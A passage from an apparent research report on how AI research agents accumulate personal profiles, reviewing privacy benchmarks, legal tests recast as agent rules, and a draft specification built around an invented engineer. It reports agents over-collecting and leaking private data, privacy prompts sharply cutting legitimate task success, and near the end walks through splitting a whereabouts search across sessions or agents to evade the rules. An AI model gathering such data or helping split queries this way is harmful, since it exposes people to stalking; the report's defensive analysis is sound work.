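In 58% of the answers that withheld a name, the model still described the person in detail. One described a research fellow in biochemical engineering at two named institutions, which could almost serve as a search query for that person. In 37% of these answers, the agent had retrieved the name before answering. Gemini 3.1 Pro never gave a correct name under the privacy prompt but retrieved it for 62% of the interviews.

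Whether that matters depends on what happens to the information next. By Norfolk's reasoning about its unsearched photographs, an agent that reads a name and then deletes it has done little harm. But many systems log what an agent reads. Someone checking only the final answers would have given Gemini a perfect score.

*PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) directly measures what agents collect. Its 1,182 test cases give an agent a routine task and access to more records than it needs. In one example, the task requires a single vital sign, but the agent also retrieves the patient's national ID number and home address. The ten agents tested took unneeded sensitive data in 7% to 52% of cases, and those that completed more tasks generally took more. Privacy prompts prevented only a small part of this collection. The test covers records that a user has authorized the agent to open, not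 the open web, but it is one of the few that would detect excessive collection even if the agent revealed none of the data.

A privacy prompt that makes an agent less likely to identify someone can also make it worse at legitimate tasks. In the experiment by Ko and colleagues, a privacy prompt cut Claude 4.5's success at finding a named person's record from 98% to 3%. Its score for completing the wider task, such as investigating suspected fake reviews, fell from 0.99 to 0.45. For GPT-5, the prompt cut success at finding the record from 85% to 2%, but the task score fell only from 0.87 to 0.82.

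### MosaicLeaks: queries that add up

An agent's search queries can also form a mosaic. A company may let a research agent read its private documents and search the web, where a search provider can see its queries. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,001 tasks to measure how much those queries reveal. Most tasks alternate between private documents and public pages, so that the answer to one question becomes part of the next.

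In one example, the agent queries the web twice about a grocery chain's online traffic growth in 2020. It then finds the figure, 15%, in a private document and uses it in a query about something else. No single query states that the chain's online traffic grew by 15%, but someone who sees all three can work it out.

To measure leakage, the researchers gave a second language model only the agent's web queries, in order. This adversary tried to do three things:

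- **Intent:** guess what the agent was researching.
- **Answers:** answer specific questions about the private documents.
- **Full information:** state true facts about the documents without being given any questions.

A judge model compared the guesses with a list of private facts. The main leakage score is the share of tasks in which at least one of the adversary's answers or statements fully or partly matched a private fact. Guessing only the topic does not count.

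A privacy prompt had inconsistent effects across six models. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model that anyone can download, it reduced leakage from 34.0% to 25.5%. The agents mainly made fewer queries, but they did not word them more carefully.

The researchers then trained the same model in two ways. Both used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. The first version was rewarded only for steps that helped solve the task. The second, called Privacy-Aware Deep Research (PA-DR), was also penalized when its queries leaked information.

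| Version of Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Tasks fully solved | Tasks with a leak | Web queries per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.7% | 34.0% | 3.8 |
| Trained for the task only | 59.3% | 51.8% | 7.4 |
| Trained with PA-DR | 58.1% | 6.5% | 5.1 |

Training only for the task made the model more successful but also made it leak more information, partly because it asked more questions. PA-DR kept nearly all of the improvement and removed most of the leakage. The model trained with PA-DR left revealing details out of more of its web queries. It named the company in 17% of them, down from 43%, and included a percentage in 5%, down from 17%.

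PA-DR's penalty treats accumulation as a separate problem. A small classifier, trained on earlier judgments, estimates the probability P that a set of queries leaks something. Let w be the newest batch of queries and W the recent queries including w. The method calculates two costs:

- Direct cost = max(0, P(w) − 0.5)
- Mosaic cost = max(0, P(W) − max(P(W without w), 0.5))

The model's penalty is the larger of the direct cost and the mosaic cost. Suppose the new batch has a 20% chance of leaking on its own, the earlier queries had a 40% chance, and together they have a 90% chance. The direct cost is zero, but the mosaic cost is 0.9 − 0.5, or 0.4. If the earlier queries had already reached 90% and the new batch added nothing, the mosaic cost would be zero. The mosaic cost resembles the extra term C in the reply to Judge Sentelle, which is the privacy at stake only when facts are combined.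 Courts have had to estimate C by intuition.

The results have limits. The adversary saw every query in order, which a real observer may not. The documents came from only three company settings, and the largest model the researchers trained had 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. One model, StepFun-3.5-Flash, wrote the list of private facts, supplied the training labels and did the main scoring. When Claude Opus 4.7 scored 100 of the tasks, it found more leakage in every condition, but the ranking stayed the same: 52% before training, 76% after training for the task and 14% with PA-DR.

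MosaicLeaks also protects the company that uses the agent. The PA-DR reward would not discourage the model from building a profile of a stranger, as long as its queries revealed none of the company's secrets.

### What agents pass on about their users

Other benchmarks test whether agents follow social norms about who should learn what, usually drawing on contextual integrity. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) introduced AgentCIBench, which tests agents that operate a user's everyday apps. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to send a colleague the list of office supplies, which is part of a shopping list that also contains personal items. The agent should send only the office supplies.

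Across 117 scenarios, the 15 agents leaked something inappropriate 68% of the time on average, and 12 of them leaked in more than half of the scenarios. How well an agent did the task did not predict how often it leaked. Claude Opus 4.7 included everything it should have in 81% of scenarios and leaked in 14%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro included everything in 97% and leaked in 98%. The researchers had searched automatically for scenarios likely to make agents overshare, so they treat the figures as a ranking, not an estimate of everyday behavior. Three simple safeguards reduced leakage by 33 to 36 percentage points among agents that attempted the task and made them more helpful.

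Leaks also build up over time. *What Does It Mean for Agentic AI to Preserve Privacy?* (Mireshghallah, 2025) describes a test in which leakage rose from zero to 20% over 50 queries. In *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026), six models handled sequences of about six tasks involving email, calendars and notes. They avoided leaks in 68% to 90% of individual steps but in only 13% to 53% of whole sequences. Multiplication explains much of this gap, since an agent that avoids a leak in 90% of steps has about a 53% chance of getting through six steps without one.

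That kind of accumulation differs from a mosaic, because each leak is a violation by itself and repetition only makes a leak more likely. But Staab and colleagues also counted disclosures that become revealing when combined with what the recipient already knows. Before the agent sends anything, their defense has it estimate what each recipient knows and could infer. This defense raised the share of sequences without a leak by 22 to 55 percentage points. An ordinary privacy prompt changed the share of safe steps by at most 3 points.

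*Got a Secret?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa, 2026) describes a simulated social network of 2,533 AI agents with invented human owners. Agents were five to eight times as likely to disclose private details after seeing another agent do so; the paper gives both figures.

All these tests depend on a judgment about what counts as inappropriate, and usually the researchers or another language model make it. For *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) instead collected 3,516 judgments from 599 annotators on 1,350 pairs of messages or other actions by agents. For each pair, the annotators marked whether either one leaked something sensitive or left out something useful, chose the better one and explained why.

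Tamber and colleagues then used these judgments to train small models. During training, a judge model compared new responses using people's judgments of earlier responses to the same task and the reasons they gave. The researchers reported strong gains on their own test and on existing privacy benchmarks.

Two annotators agreed 78% of the time about whether a response leaked information, so even a model that matched human opinion perfectly would displease some people. The annotators saw only the two responses, not the records the agent had read to produce them. A model can therefore learn from their judgments what to leave out of an email, but not how to tell when it has read too much about somebody.

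### What developers' rules cover

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models behave. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) opposed using the company's models for mass surveillance and committed OpenAI to "safeguarding individuals' privacy in their interactions with AI". The privacy commitment most naturally protects users, but the subject of a profile may never have interacted with the AI.

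The ban on mass surveillance protects people who are not users, but it covers only surveillance of many people, as did Anthropic's similar restriction on the Defense Department. A detailed file on one private person, such as the driver seen eight times outside a cancer clinic, isn't mass surveillance in any ordinary sense. Neither of these general commitments separately addresses the accumulation of facts about one person, so a developer needs a more specific rule for it.

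OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including harm minimization, and expects more capable models to use judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. If no instruction addresses a particular profile, the model has to decide for itself how many harmless facts are too many. Judge Davis faced that question about Norfolk's cameras and declined to give a number.

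## How would each legal test read as a rule for an agent?

Most of the courts' tests would make poor rules for a research agent. Of the six tests applied below, five would let an agent work out where a stranger spends her Tuesday evenings, and two of those five would also obstruct an ordinary check on her career. The other test would stop the search for her Tuesday location, but only because no single web page happens to give the answer.

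Judges wrote these tests for police officers. The rules, example and draft specification below are this report's analysis based on those tests, and they are not law.

### What an agent needs from a rule

In *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court wrote that the legitimacy of an expectation of privacy depends less on fixed rules than on "guideposts" that go back to the founding. A court can work that way because lawyers argue each case at length and judges explain the result. An agent may face a similar decision a hundred times in one task with nobody watching. A usable rule for it should meet three requirements:

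1. The agent can observe everything the rule depends on.
2. The agent can apply the rule before it opens a page.
3. Two testers who read the same log would agree on whether the agent followed the rule.

The second requirement resembles Kagan's reason for wanting police to know at the start whether they are conducting a search. It is hard for an agent to meet, because the agent may have only a page's title and a line or two of text to go on. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that meets it inside an organization. When a user asks a question, the system finds candidate documents, and a fixed program decides which ones the user may see before the language model reads any of them. This works because someone has already labeled every document with its sensitivity and permitted readers, which nobody has done for the open web.

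### Twelve public items about one person

Suppose a user gives an agent the name and employer of Ruth Ansley, an invented bridge engineer who holds no public office. The agent searches and finds twelve items.

| Item | What it discloses | Useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Employer's staff page | Her current job | Professional record |
| State licensing record | Licensed since 2011, no discipline | Professional record |
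| Conference program, 2014 | A talk on inspecting old bridges | Professional record |
| Trade magazine, 2019 | She led a bridge repair | Professional record |
| City council minutes, 2023 | She advised closing a bridge | Professional record |
| Race results, October 2026 | Her time and her running club | Tuesday evenings |
| The club's training page | Tuesday runs start at 6:30 p.m. from a boathouse or a school track | Tuesday evenings |
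| Tagged photograph, October 2026 | Ruth at the boathouse on a Tuesday | Tuesday evenings |
| Another tagged photograph, October 2026 | Ruth there on a different Tuesday | Tuesday evenings |
| School newsletter, October 2026 | She collects the chess team at 6 p.m. on Tuesdays | Tuesday evenings |
| Property record | Her home address | Neither |
| Charity's donor list | A gift to an addiction recovery charity | Neither |

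The user might ask the agent to check Ruth's professional record before a meeting, or to work out where she is on Tuesday evenings. Each task needs five of the items. Neither needs the property record, but anyone who combines that record with where she is on Tuesday evenings also learns when her house is likely to be empty.

### A cap on time or number

A duration threshold could become the rule *stop after ten facts about one person, or when the facts span more than 30 days*. The numbers are arbitrary, as they would be in a statute. An agent can keep a running count of the facts and their dates, and check both before it opens the next page.

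The cap would restrict the wrong research in Ruth's case. The agent would have to stop compiling her professional record because it spans fifteen years, but it could report her Tuesday evenings from five items that describe a single October. A long record from police tracking means that somebody watched for a long time, but a long record on the web may only mean that the person has had a long career.

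Testers would also disagree about what counts as one fact, since a page of race results may list nine races. They could count pages instead, but then a public running log with a year of routes and start times would count only once. The Supreme Court gave a more basic reason to distrust such limits in *Chatrie*. It repeated that the Fourth Amendment, where it applies, does so regardless of "the quality or quantity of information" the government obtains.

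A cap is still useful as a signal. An agent that has collected ten facts about a private person should probably find out why the user wants them, even if ten isn't the right number.

### A pattern that no source shows

*Maynard*'s whole-picture argument suggests a different rule: *do not draw a conclusion about a person that none of the sources states*. To apply this rule, the agent needs its sources and its draft conclusion. Testers can check each source for the conclusion. They may disagree about whether a source states something or only hints at it, but they are all reading the same text.

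This is the only one of the six rules that stops the Tuesday task, because no page lists where Ruth is on Tuesday evenings. If the club had posted a list of its regular runners for each night, the agent could have copied the answer under this rule. The rule also forbids harmless conclusions, such as that Ruth has fifteen years of experience with bridges. No source states this, but a reader would infer it from her license record and the later items, and research consists mostly of combining sources in this way.

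Limiting the rule to certain kinds of conclusion would help. Gurung and colleagues describe an earlier benchmark, TOP-Bench, which tests whether agents combine harmless results from several tools into a sensitive conclusion in their final answer. A routine that would let a stranger find someone should count as sensitive, but fifteen years of bridge work would not.

Timing is the harder problem, because an agent usually discovers a pattern by reading the pages that make it up. It can at least judge the request before it searches. If a user asks "Where is she on Tuesday evenings?", the agent knows the user wants a routine, but it can't tell from "Tell me about Ruth Ansley" whether the search will reveal one.

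### What a person could have done by hand

As a rule for an agent, Alito's test of past practical limits would read: *gather only what the user could practically have gathered without the agent*. This rule fails all three requirements. The agent cannot observe how much time, money or skill the user has, so it cannot apply the rule in advance, and two testers could imagine very different users. They could also imagine different years, which matters because a person with a search engine can do in ten minutes what once took a clerk several trips to a courthouse.

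Even with an agreed baseline, the rule would not protect Ruth. Anyone could find her race results, her club's schedule and the photographs in an evening, so the rule would let the agent find them too. Alito relied on the cost of surveillance to deter police from following people without a strong reason, but a stalker may be happy to spend an evening on one person. The rule could also stop a homeowner's agent from checking a contractor's license in all fifty states, which is tedious by hand but reveals little about anyone's private life.

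The test still explains well why cheap profiling is a new problem, but it gives an agent no usable instruction, so the draft specification leaves it out.

### Access to a near-complete record

The capability test from *Chatrie* makes a clearer instruction: *do not query a source that holds a near-complete record of people's movements or contacts, however little you need from it*. A broker's database of phone locations would qualify, as might a national network of plate readers. To apply the rule, the agent only needs to know which source it is about to use. A developer can keep a list of such sources, the agent can consult it before every query, and testers can check the agent's log against it.

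A program outside the model could enforce the list. The gate that Thornton and colleagues built doesn't read the wording of a request, so rephrasing the request can't change its decision.

One objection comes from *Karo*, the second beeper case. In a passage that Kerr quotes, the Supreme Court wrote that it had never treated "potential, as opposed to actual, invasions of privacy" as searches. The rule above mostly avoids this objection because it applies to querying the database, not to owning it or having access to it. But the rule can be too strict. An agent would have to refuse if a missing hiker's family asked it to look up her phone's last location.

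For Ruth, the rule doesn't distinguish the meeting from the Tuesday search. It allows both tasks, because none of the twelve sources covers much of her life. Someone could argue that the web as a whole is a near-complete record and that the agent has access to all of it, in which case the rule forbids both tasks, along with nearly everything else a research agent does.

### Sensitive associations

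Taken literally, Sotomayor's list from *Jones* gives the rule *do not collect or report facts that reveal a private person's family, political, professional, religious or sexual associations*. This rule produces the worst result of the six. It would stop the agent from checking Ruth's career, because professional associations are on the list, but would let it report where she will be on Tuesday, because jogging past a boathouse is not.

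Removing "professional" and adding health fixes the first error. The agent would then leave out the donor list, which suggests addiction in Ruth's family, whatever the task. But a general ban would still block some reasonable questions, such as whether a hospital chaplain is really ordained. The rule also needs to cover places and times, because disclosing a person's whereabouts can be dangerous even when they show nothing about her beliefs.

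To apply this rule, somebody has to judge the category of each fact. Thornton and colleagues tested how well language models label documents, using 105 invented clinic documents and 2,520 pairings of a document with a person who might request it. Models identified the correct sensitivity level for 78% to 86% of the documents, but some gave the correct list of permitted readers for as few as 23%. When a model labeled the same documents five times with identical instructions, between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 access decisions changed. On 214 cases based on court rulings about health privacy, the most accurate configuration allowed 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibited.

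These results suggest that a model can be trusted more to recognize that a page concerns religion than to decide who should see it. Even to recognize the topic, the agent often has to open the page first. It may also infer an illness from pages that never mention one. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) concedes that contextual integrity at first glance seems as vulnerable to such inferences as other theories of privacy.

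### A purpose that limits the search

A warrant must set out the scope of the search "with particularity", words the Supreme Court quoted in *Chatrie*. The equivalent rule for an agent is *collect only what the user's stated task needs, and stop when you have it*. The agent can identify which part of the task a page would serve before opening it. If it records this in a log, testers can compare the log with the user's request.

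For Ruth's professional record, this rule works better than any other. The agent reads the five relevant items and leaves the other seven alone, so a routine check doesn't grow into a profile. But the rule can make the agent miss something important. If Ruth had lost a lawsuit over falsified inspections under an earlier surname, the agent might skip the court record because it looked irrelevant without being read.

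The rule fails on the Tuesday task because the request is already specific, so an agent that finds the boathouse and then stops has obeyed it. Particularity limits how far officers may search, while probable cause and a judge's approval determine whether they may search at all. An agent that follows only the particularity rule has no basis for refusing a request made for a harmful purpose.

The agent also cannot verify the user's stated purpose. *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, a paper by Datta, Blocki and colleagues on enforcing privacy laws with software, treats purposes as subjective. A log can show what a hospital disclosed and to whom, but a person may have to judge whether the disclosure was for treatment. Testers can therefore agree on whether an agent kept to the stated purpose without knowing whether the user told the truth.

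### Where the rules disagree

| Rule | Professional record | Tuesday evenings | Requirements it meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of ten facts or 30 days | Blocks: facts span 15 years | Allows: five facts from one month | Inputs and timing; agreement only if testers define a fact |
| No pattern beyond the sources | Allows the facts, blocks "fifteen years' experience" | Blocks | Inputs and mostly agreement; timing only when the request itself asks for a pattern |
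| What a person could do by hand | Allows | Allows | None |
| No near-complete records | Allows | Allows | All three, given a list of sources |
| No sensitive associations, read literally | Blocks | Allows | Timing only sometimes; models label inconsistently |
| Only what the task needs | Allows, with five items | Allows, with five items | All three, but nobody verifies the purpose |

The ban on near-complete records best meets the requirements, but it does not protect Ruth, because it depends on the kind of database and the danger to her comes from ordinary pages. The pattern rule covers that danger but is hard to apply in time. An agent could apply it sooner if it tracked how close it was to learning something it should not.

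### Measuring accumulation in bits

Information theory offers a way to do this. According to EFF, a fact that is true of a share *p* of people provides −log₂ *p* bits of identifying information. Each bit halves the number of possible people, and about 33 bits single out one person on Earth. A birthday without the year provides 8.51 bits. *Quantifying the information content of personal data* (Cook, 2017) combines a birthday with a person's sex and a ZIP code of 7,500 residents, for a total of 25 bits. Dividing the 7,500 residents by two sexes and 365 birthdays leaves about ten people who match.

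Bits from different facts can be added together only when the facts are independent. A person's star sign gives 3.58 bits if you know nothing else about them, but none if you already know their birthday. EFF also notes that if you know a person was born in December, learning that they are a Capricorn adds 1.63 bits. An agent therefore has to assess how much a new fact adds to those already in its notes.

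The user has already identified Ruth, so the agent in her case should track how much it learns about her home and routine instead. Suppose it divides her city into 1,024 squares and estimates the probability that she is in the boathouse's square at 7 p.m. on a Tuesday. Each item adds log₂(new probability ÷ old probability) bits of evidence that she is there. The probabilities below are invented.

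| After reading | Probability of the boathouse | Bits gained | Bits still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 1,024 | n/a | 10.0 |
| Race results | 1 in 16 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Club's training page | 1 in 2 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| First photograph | 80% | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Second photograph | 90% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| School newsletter | 90% | 0.0 | 0.2 |

If the agent must stop when a guess has better than a one in four chance of being right (fewer than two bits missing), the club's training page takes it over the limit. That page doesn't mention Ruth, so an agent that checked each page for personal information or counted facts about her would find nothing on it. To stop in time, the agent would have to predict from the race results that the training schedule would complete the answer.

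Counting the bits gained also avoids both errors of the 50% threshold that Bellovin and colleagues proposed. The threshold misses evidence that raises the probability of an illness from one in a thousand to 40%, a gain of 8.6 bits, and it flags a guess of "married" that uses no evidence and so gains no bits.

The calculation looks more exact than it is. Ruth's starting figure of ten bits depends on how finely the agent divides the city, and every later figure depends on a model's estimate of a probability. Even with census data, researchers have disagreed about the much simpler question of what share of Americans could be identified by ZIP code, sex and full date of birth. Cook cites Latanya Sweeney's figure of 87% in *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate*, while Hayes (2014) reported another researcher's figure of a little over 60%.

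The estimate also covers only the questions its designers thought to ask. For example, the newsletter scores zero for 7 p.m., even though it shows that Ruth is outside a school at six.

Even when each step is limited, the total still has to be tracked. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied chains of agents in which each one has private information and passes its output to the next. They proved that if every agent's output reveals at most ε bits about its own private information, the final output of *N* agents reveals at most (2ᴺ − 1)ε bits. With five agents and a limit of 0.1 bits each, the guaranteed maximum is 3.1 bits, although the individual limits add up to only 0.5. The actual leak may be much smaller. The result concerns the agents' own private information, not profiles of strangers, but a company that divides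 research among several agents would have the same reason to keep one shared estimate of the total revealed.

Developers could avoid some of the arithmetic by adapting the method in MosaicLeaks. They would show a second model only the agent's notes and have it guess the subject's home, routine or hidden identity. For test subjects whose details they already know, they could count the correct guesses.

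### Writing privacy norms in temporal logic

A bit count measures how revealing the facts are, but it doesn't account for who receives them or what happened earlier. Temporal logic can express both. It adds terms such as "always", "at some earlier time" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta et al., 2006), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, used it to express some norms of contextual integrity as formulas. The paper found that temporal logic could capture many notions of privacy in American laws on health records, children's data and bank customers.

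DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010), in *Logical Specification of the GLBA and HIPAA Privacy Laws*, extended the logic and used it to write out large parts of the health and banking laws. The basic formula that they started from is, in essence:

Always, for every sender *a*, recipient *b* and message *m*: send(*a*, *b*, *m*) → (P₁ or P₂ or …) and (N₁ and N₂ and …)

Each P is a positive norm, a condition that permits the message. Each N is a negative norm, a condition the message must satisfy. A message complies if it meets at least one positive norm and every negative norm that applies. For example, a positive norm in the health law lets a hospital disclose records for treatment. A negative norm requires the patient's authorization, with some exceptions, before anyone discloses psychotherapy notes.

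Some norms also depend on events before or after the message. The slides *Understanding Privacy and Contextual Integrity* give the example of a bank that must notify customers either before or after it shares their data with unaffiliated companies. A program can check a condition about the past before it sends anything, but it can't check whether the bank will keep a promise later, so rules that depend on future events fail the second requirement.

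The most useful part of the logic for a mosaic rule is its record of what each person knows. Let *K* be what the recipient already knows and *M* the contents of the new message. Afterwards the recipient knows cl(*K* ∪ *M*), which means both sets of facts and everything that a list of inference rules lets someone derive from them. DeYoung and colleagues give the rule that street, city and state together reveal the postal code. A developer could add a rule that a person's running club, its schedule and her attendance together reveal where she is on Tuesdays. The norm protecting Ruth would then be:

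For every message *M* the agent sends the user, if Ruth's Tuesday whereabouts are in cl(*K* ∪ *M*), they were already in *K*.

This norm would apply even if the user learned the name of the club last week and asked only for its schedule today.

It has serious limits, though. *K* covers what the agent has told the user but not what the user found elsewhere, which the agent cannot observe. Somebody also has to write the inference rules in advance. In DeYoung and colleagues' system, each rule must hold for everyone, and they left rules about particular people to later work. "Ruth usually runs on Tuesdays" is neither certain nor true of everyone. The bit count handles a probability like this better.

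The formulas also can be applied only once someone has worked out what each message is about. DeYoung and colleagues left that to an "oracle", an outside source of correct answers that they did not try to build. A research agent would probably use a language model for this, with the inconsistency that Thornton and colleagues measured.

Checking compliance was harder than writing the norms. According to the *Report on the NSF Workshop on Formal Methods for Security* (2016), Barth and colleagues could at first enforce only norms written in a simpler logic than the one they had used to state them. Later programs could monitor norms written in a restricted part of the richer logic. Datta and colleagues described one that reads an incomplete log, marks each condition as true, false or unknown, checks as much of the policy as it can, and leaves the rest for later evidence or a human auditor.

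Some laws can't be written as formulas. DeYoung and colleagues had to omit a requirement that regulators set "appropriate standards" for protecting customer records, because it does not specify what anyone must do. A developer's instruction to "respect privacy" has the same defect.

### A draft specification

The draft below uses the purpose rule to define the agent's ordinary work. It keeps the ban on near-complete records, shortens the list of sensitive subjects, and uses the cap as a reason to ask a question. The pattern rule covers only a person's home, regular whereabouts and hidden identity, but it also applies when a single page states the answer outright.

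**Scope.** These rules apply when the agent gathers information about an identifiable private person other than the user.

By default, the agent continues. It may open public pages and report the facts needed for the stated task. Before opening each page, it logs which part of the task the page is meant to help with.

| Trigger | When the agent checks | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| A page or fact does not serve the stated task | Before opening the page, and again before taking notes | **Narrow:** skip it and keep it out of the notes and the answer |
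| A fact reveals health, religion, politics, sex life or details about the person's children, and the task does not require it | As soon as a title, summary or page shows it | **Narrow:** leave it out and do not look for more |
| The agent's notes would soon give someone better than a one in four chance of guessing the person's home, regular whereabouts or hidden identity | Before each new page | **Narrow:** abandon that line of research and delete the facts that serve only that line |
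| The user has given a name but no task, or the agent has collected ten facts about the person | Before the next search | **Ask** what the user needs to do or decide |
| The user asks for the person's home, regular whereabouts or the name behind an anonymous account | Before the first search | **Decline** that part and suggest another route, such as writing to the person at work |
| A source is on the developer's list of near-complete records | Before the query | **Decline** to use that source |

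If several triggers apply, the agent takes the strictest action. Declining is the strictest, followed by asking and then narrowing. An exception, such as one for serving court papers, would need its own entry.

The log matters because a successful answer can hide a violation. In a small trial of an agent that handled a user's email and calendar, Staab and colleagues found 87 privacy failures in 240 steps. The agent had completed the user's task in 67 of them. They also argue that no rule written in advance can cover every combination of circumstances. For most of the agent's work, the draft follows this view and lets the agent judge which pages serve a task. It sets fixed rules only for a few kinds of information that could lead a stranger to someone's home.

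PrivacyFlow, the system that Staab and colleagues built, can ask users about sharing their own information, which they are entitled to decide. But the user who asks about Ruth cannot consent for her, so the agent asks the user about the task rather than for permission.

Under the draft, the agent could check Ruth's career using the five professional items without opening the other seven. It would decline the Tuesday request before searching. If the user wrote only "Tell me about Ruth Ansley", the agent would ask why they wanted the information. A user who falsely claimed to have a meeting with her would get her professional record but nothing about the boathouse, because no stated purpose overrides the rule about whereabouts.

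## Which cases would defeat such rules?

Splitting a task is the easiest way to defeat the draft specification, because each agent checks only its own notes. Requests for an address or a hidden name are also difficult, because a dangerous person can ask in the same words as someone who really needs it. Developers can repair many of these failures. But to catch a task that someone has split over several sessions, they would have to record who asked about whom, which creates a new collection of facts about people.

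### One profile in several pieces

A user could get around the draft by splitting a search across two sessions. Suppose a man wants to know where Ruth Ansley is on Tuesday evenings and expects an agent to refuse if he asks directly. On Monday he tells the agent that he is inviting local runners to a charity race, and asks which club Ruth belongs to. The agent finds the race results and names the club. On the invented figures from Ruth's example, he now has a 1 in 16 chance of guessing where she is at 7 p.m. on a Tuesday, which is under the limit of 1 in 4. On Wednesday he opens a new session and asks when and where the club trains. The draft doesn't cover that question because it isn't about a person. He now has an even chance of finding her, although neither session broke a rule.

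He could also have given the two questions to two agents at once, or had a friend ask one of them. Research systems often divide work this way for ordinary reasons. A lead agent might send one worker to the sports results and another to club websites, and each worker receives only its own instructions and pages. A new session also starts without the old one's text unless the developer gives the agent a memory. That memory normally covers a single account, and agents from different developers share nothing.

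*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) studies how pieces of information that are harmless separately can become harmful when someone combines them by questioning several agents. In its example, one agent matches customer numbers to names, another holds purchase records, and a third holds insurance claims. Someone who questions all three can work out that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, is checking himself for one, because he bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test. The paper compares ways for the agents to decide what to answer in 119 scenarios, including some where combining the information is harmful and others where it is useful.

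| How the agents decided | Harmful queries blocked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Each reasoned step by step | As low as 31–39% | 64–76% |
| Each guessed what the questioner was after | 89–97% | 53–62% |
| All shared their query histories and voted | 86–90% | 66–70% |

In the voting method, one agent's objection was enough to block an answer. The attacker received a correct plan in advance, so the results without a strong defense are close to a worst case. The agents were guarding private tables, whereas if a research agent withholds a public page, the user may simply find it with a search engine.

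Asif and Amiri tested their theory about chains of agents on small models answering medical exam questions. With one model, their measure of leakage rose from 0.49 for a chain of two agents to 1.05 for a chain of five. When they penalized leakage during training, the figures fell to 0.06 and 0.14, but success on harmless tasks dropped by about six percentage points. In their formula, a leak by the first of five agents can count sixteen times as much as the same leak by the last, because every later agent may pass it on.

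A developer can repair the draft for a single job by having the lead agent keep one tally of everything its workers have found about Ruth, check that tally against the one-in-four limit, and delete it when the job ends. To cover one user over several sessions, the developer would have to keep the tally after each job ends. Neither repair works if a user goes to two developers or shares answers with a friend, because no system has both halves of the information.

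A developer also should not simply add up what different users ask. If a recruiter looked up Ruth's career and a new club member asked about training times, a combined count could block the club member because of what the recruiter had learned. This is Kerr's question of which acts to group, and an agent has even less information than a court to answer it.

### The record needed to notice

The developer can connect Monday's question with Wednesday's only by storing a record that this man asked about Ruth and learned the name of her club. That creates a file on Ruth, who may never have used the product, and another on the man. Someone who searched these files by name could see who had been looking for whom, which no public page shows. In *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court was troubled by a database that officials could search after the fact, and these files would form another such database.

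*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska et al., 2026), which followed a March 2026 workshop of thirty experts, describes a paradox of traceability: the logs that make an agent accountable can themselves become surveillance. It recommends layered audit trails, limited access, and separate retention rules for routine data and for evidence that regulators need. It also cautions that engineering alone cannot settle how much privacy to give up for accountability.

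Storing only the dangerous facts would help, but developers often can't tell which those are. For *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 288 invented histories in which no single session reveals a secret but the whole history does. In one, a user notes an appointment date, later mentions a booking code, and then finds a directory showing that the code means counseling at a certain clinic. When the agent stores the date, nothing marks it as sensitive. A small model, tested with six memory systems, then did an everyday task that didn't require the secret, with instructions not to volunteer private facts. It still disclosed the full secret in 6% to 14% of cases, and in 23% when it could read the entire history. These secrets were about the user, but Ruth's running club would look just as harmless when an agent stored it.

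Removing names from the records doesn't make them safe either. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan and removed messages in which people described themselves. A language model could still usually identify a user's country, and the first 5% of the history contained most of that signal. According to *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026), an agent's accumulated record can also leak through the agent's dealings with outside services or through unauthorized access.

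AI companies already face this problem with cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that checking each interaction and then discarding it is not enough, because the most sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts. The company therefore began keeping business customers' data from its most capable models for 30 days, and is now introducing a version in which customers store the data themselves. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system in which software looks for patterns across interactions and OpenAI's staff see only the type and severity of an alert. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) notes that OpenAI's system does not cover its consumer plans.

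Letting customers hold their own logs works for a bank, which wants to know if an employee is misusing the model. It would not work if the customer were a man looking for Ruth, because he would control the evidence against himself.

A developer has at least three ways to limit what it keeps:

| Approach | What the developer keeps | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Retention limit | Full records for a fixed period | A user who waits |
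| Local counter | A running tally within one conversation | Anything in other sessions |
| Review of finished reports only | Nothing after the review | Reports that are harmless until someone combines them |

**Retention limits** suit attacks that happen in bursts. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who rewords the same request hundreds of times to find a version the model will answer. Thirty days of records would show that. But Ruth may stay in the same running club for years, so the man can ask his second question on day 31. The limits also have exceptions, which mean a company would keep its records about Ruth longest if someone seemed to be hunting for her. Anthropic may keep a flagged chat for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven, and OpenAI may keep deleted chats longer than 30 days for legal or security reasons.

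**A local counter** avoids a central file. *CAMP* (2026) describes one that sits between a user and a model, tracks the personal details building up in a conversation, and intervenes before they could identify the user. In all four test scenarios, filters that checked one message at a time let the full profile through. A similar counter could track what an agent learns about Ruth, but it would reset to zero on Wednesday.

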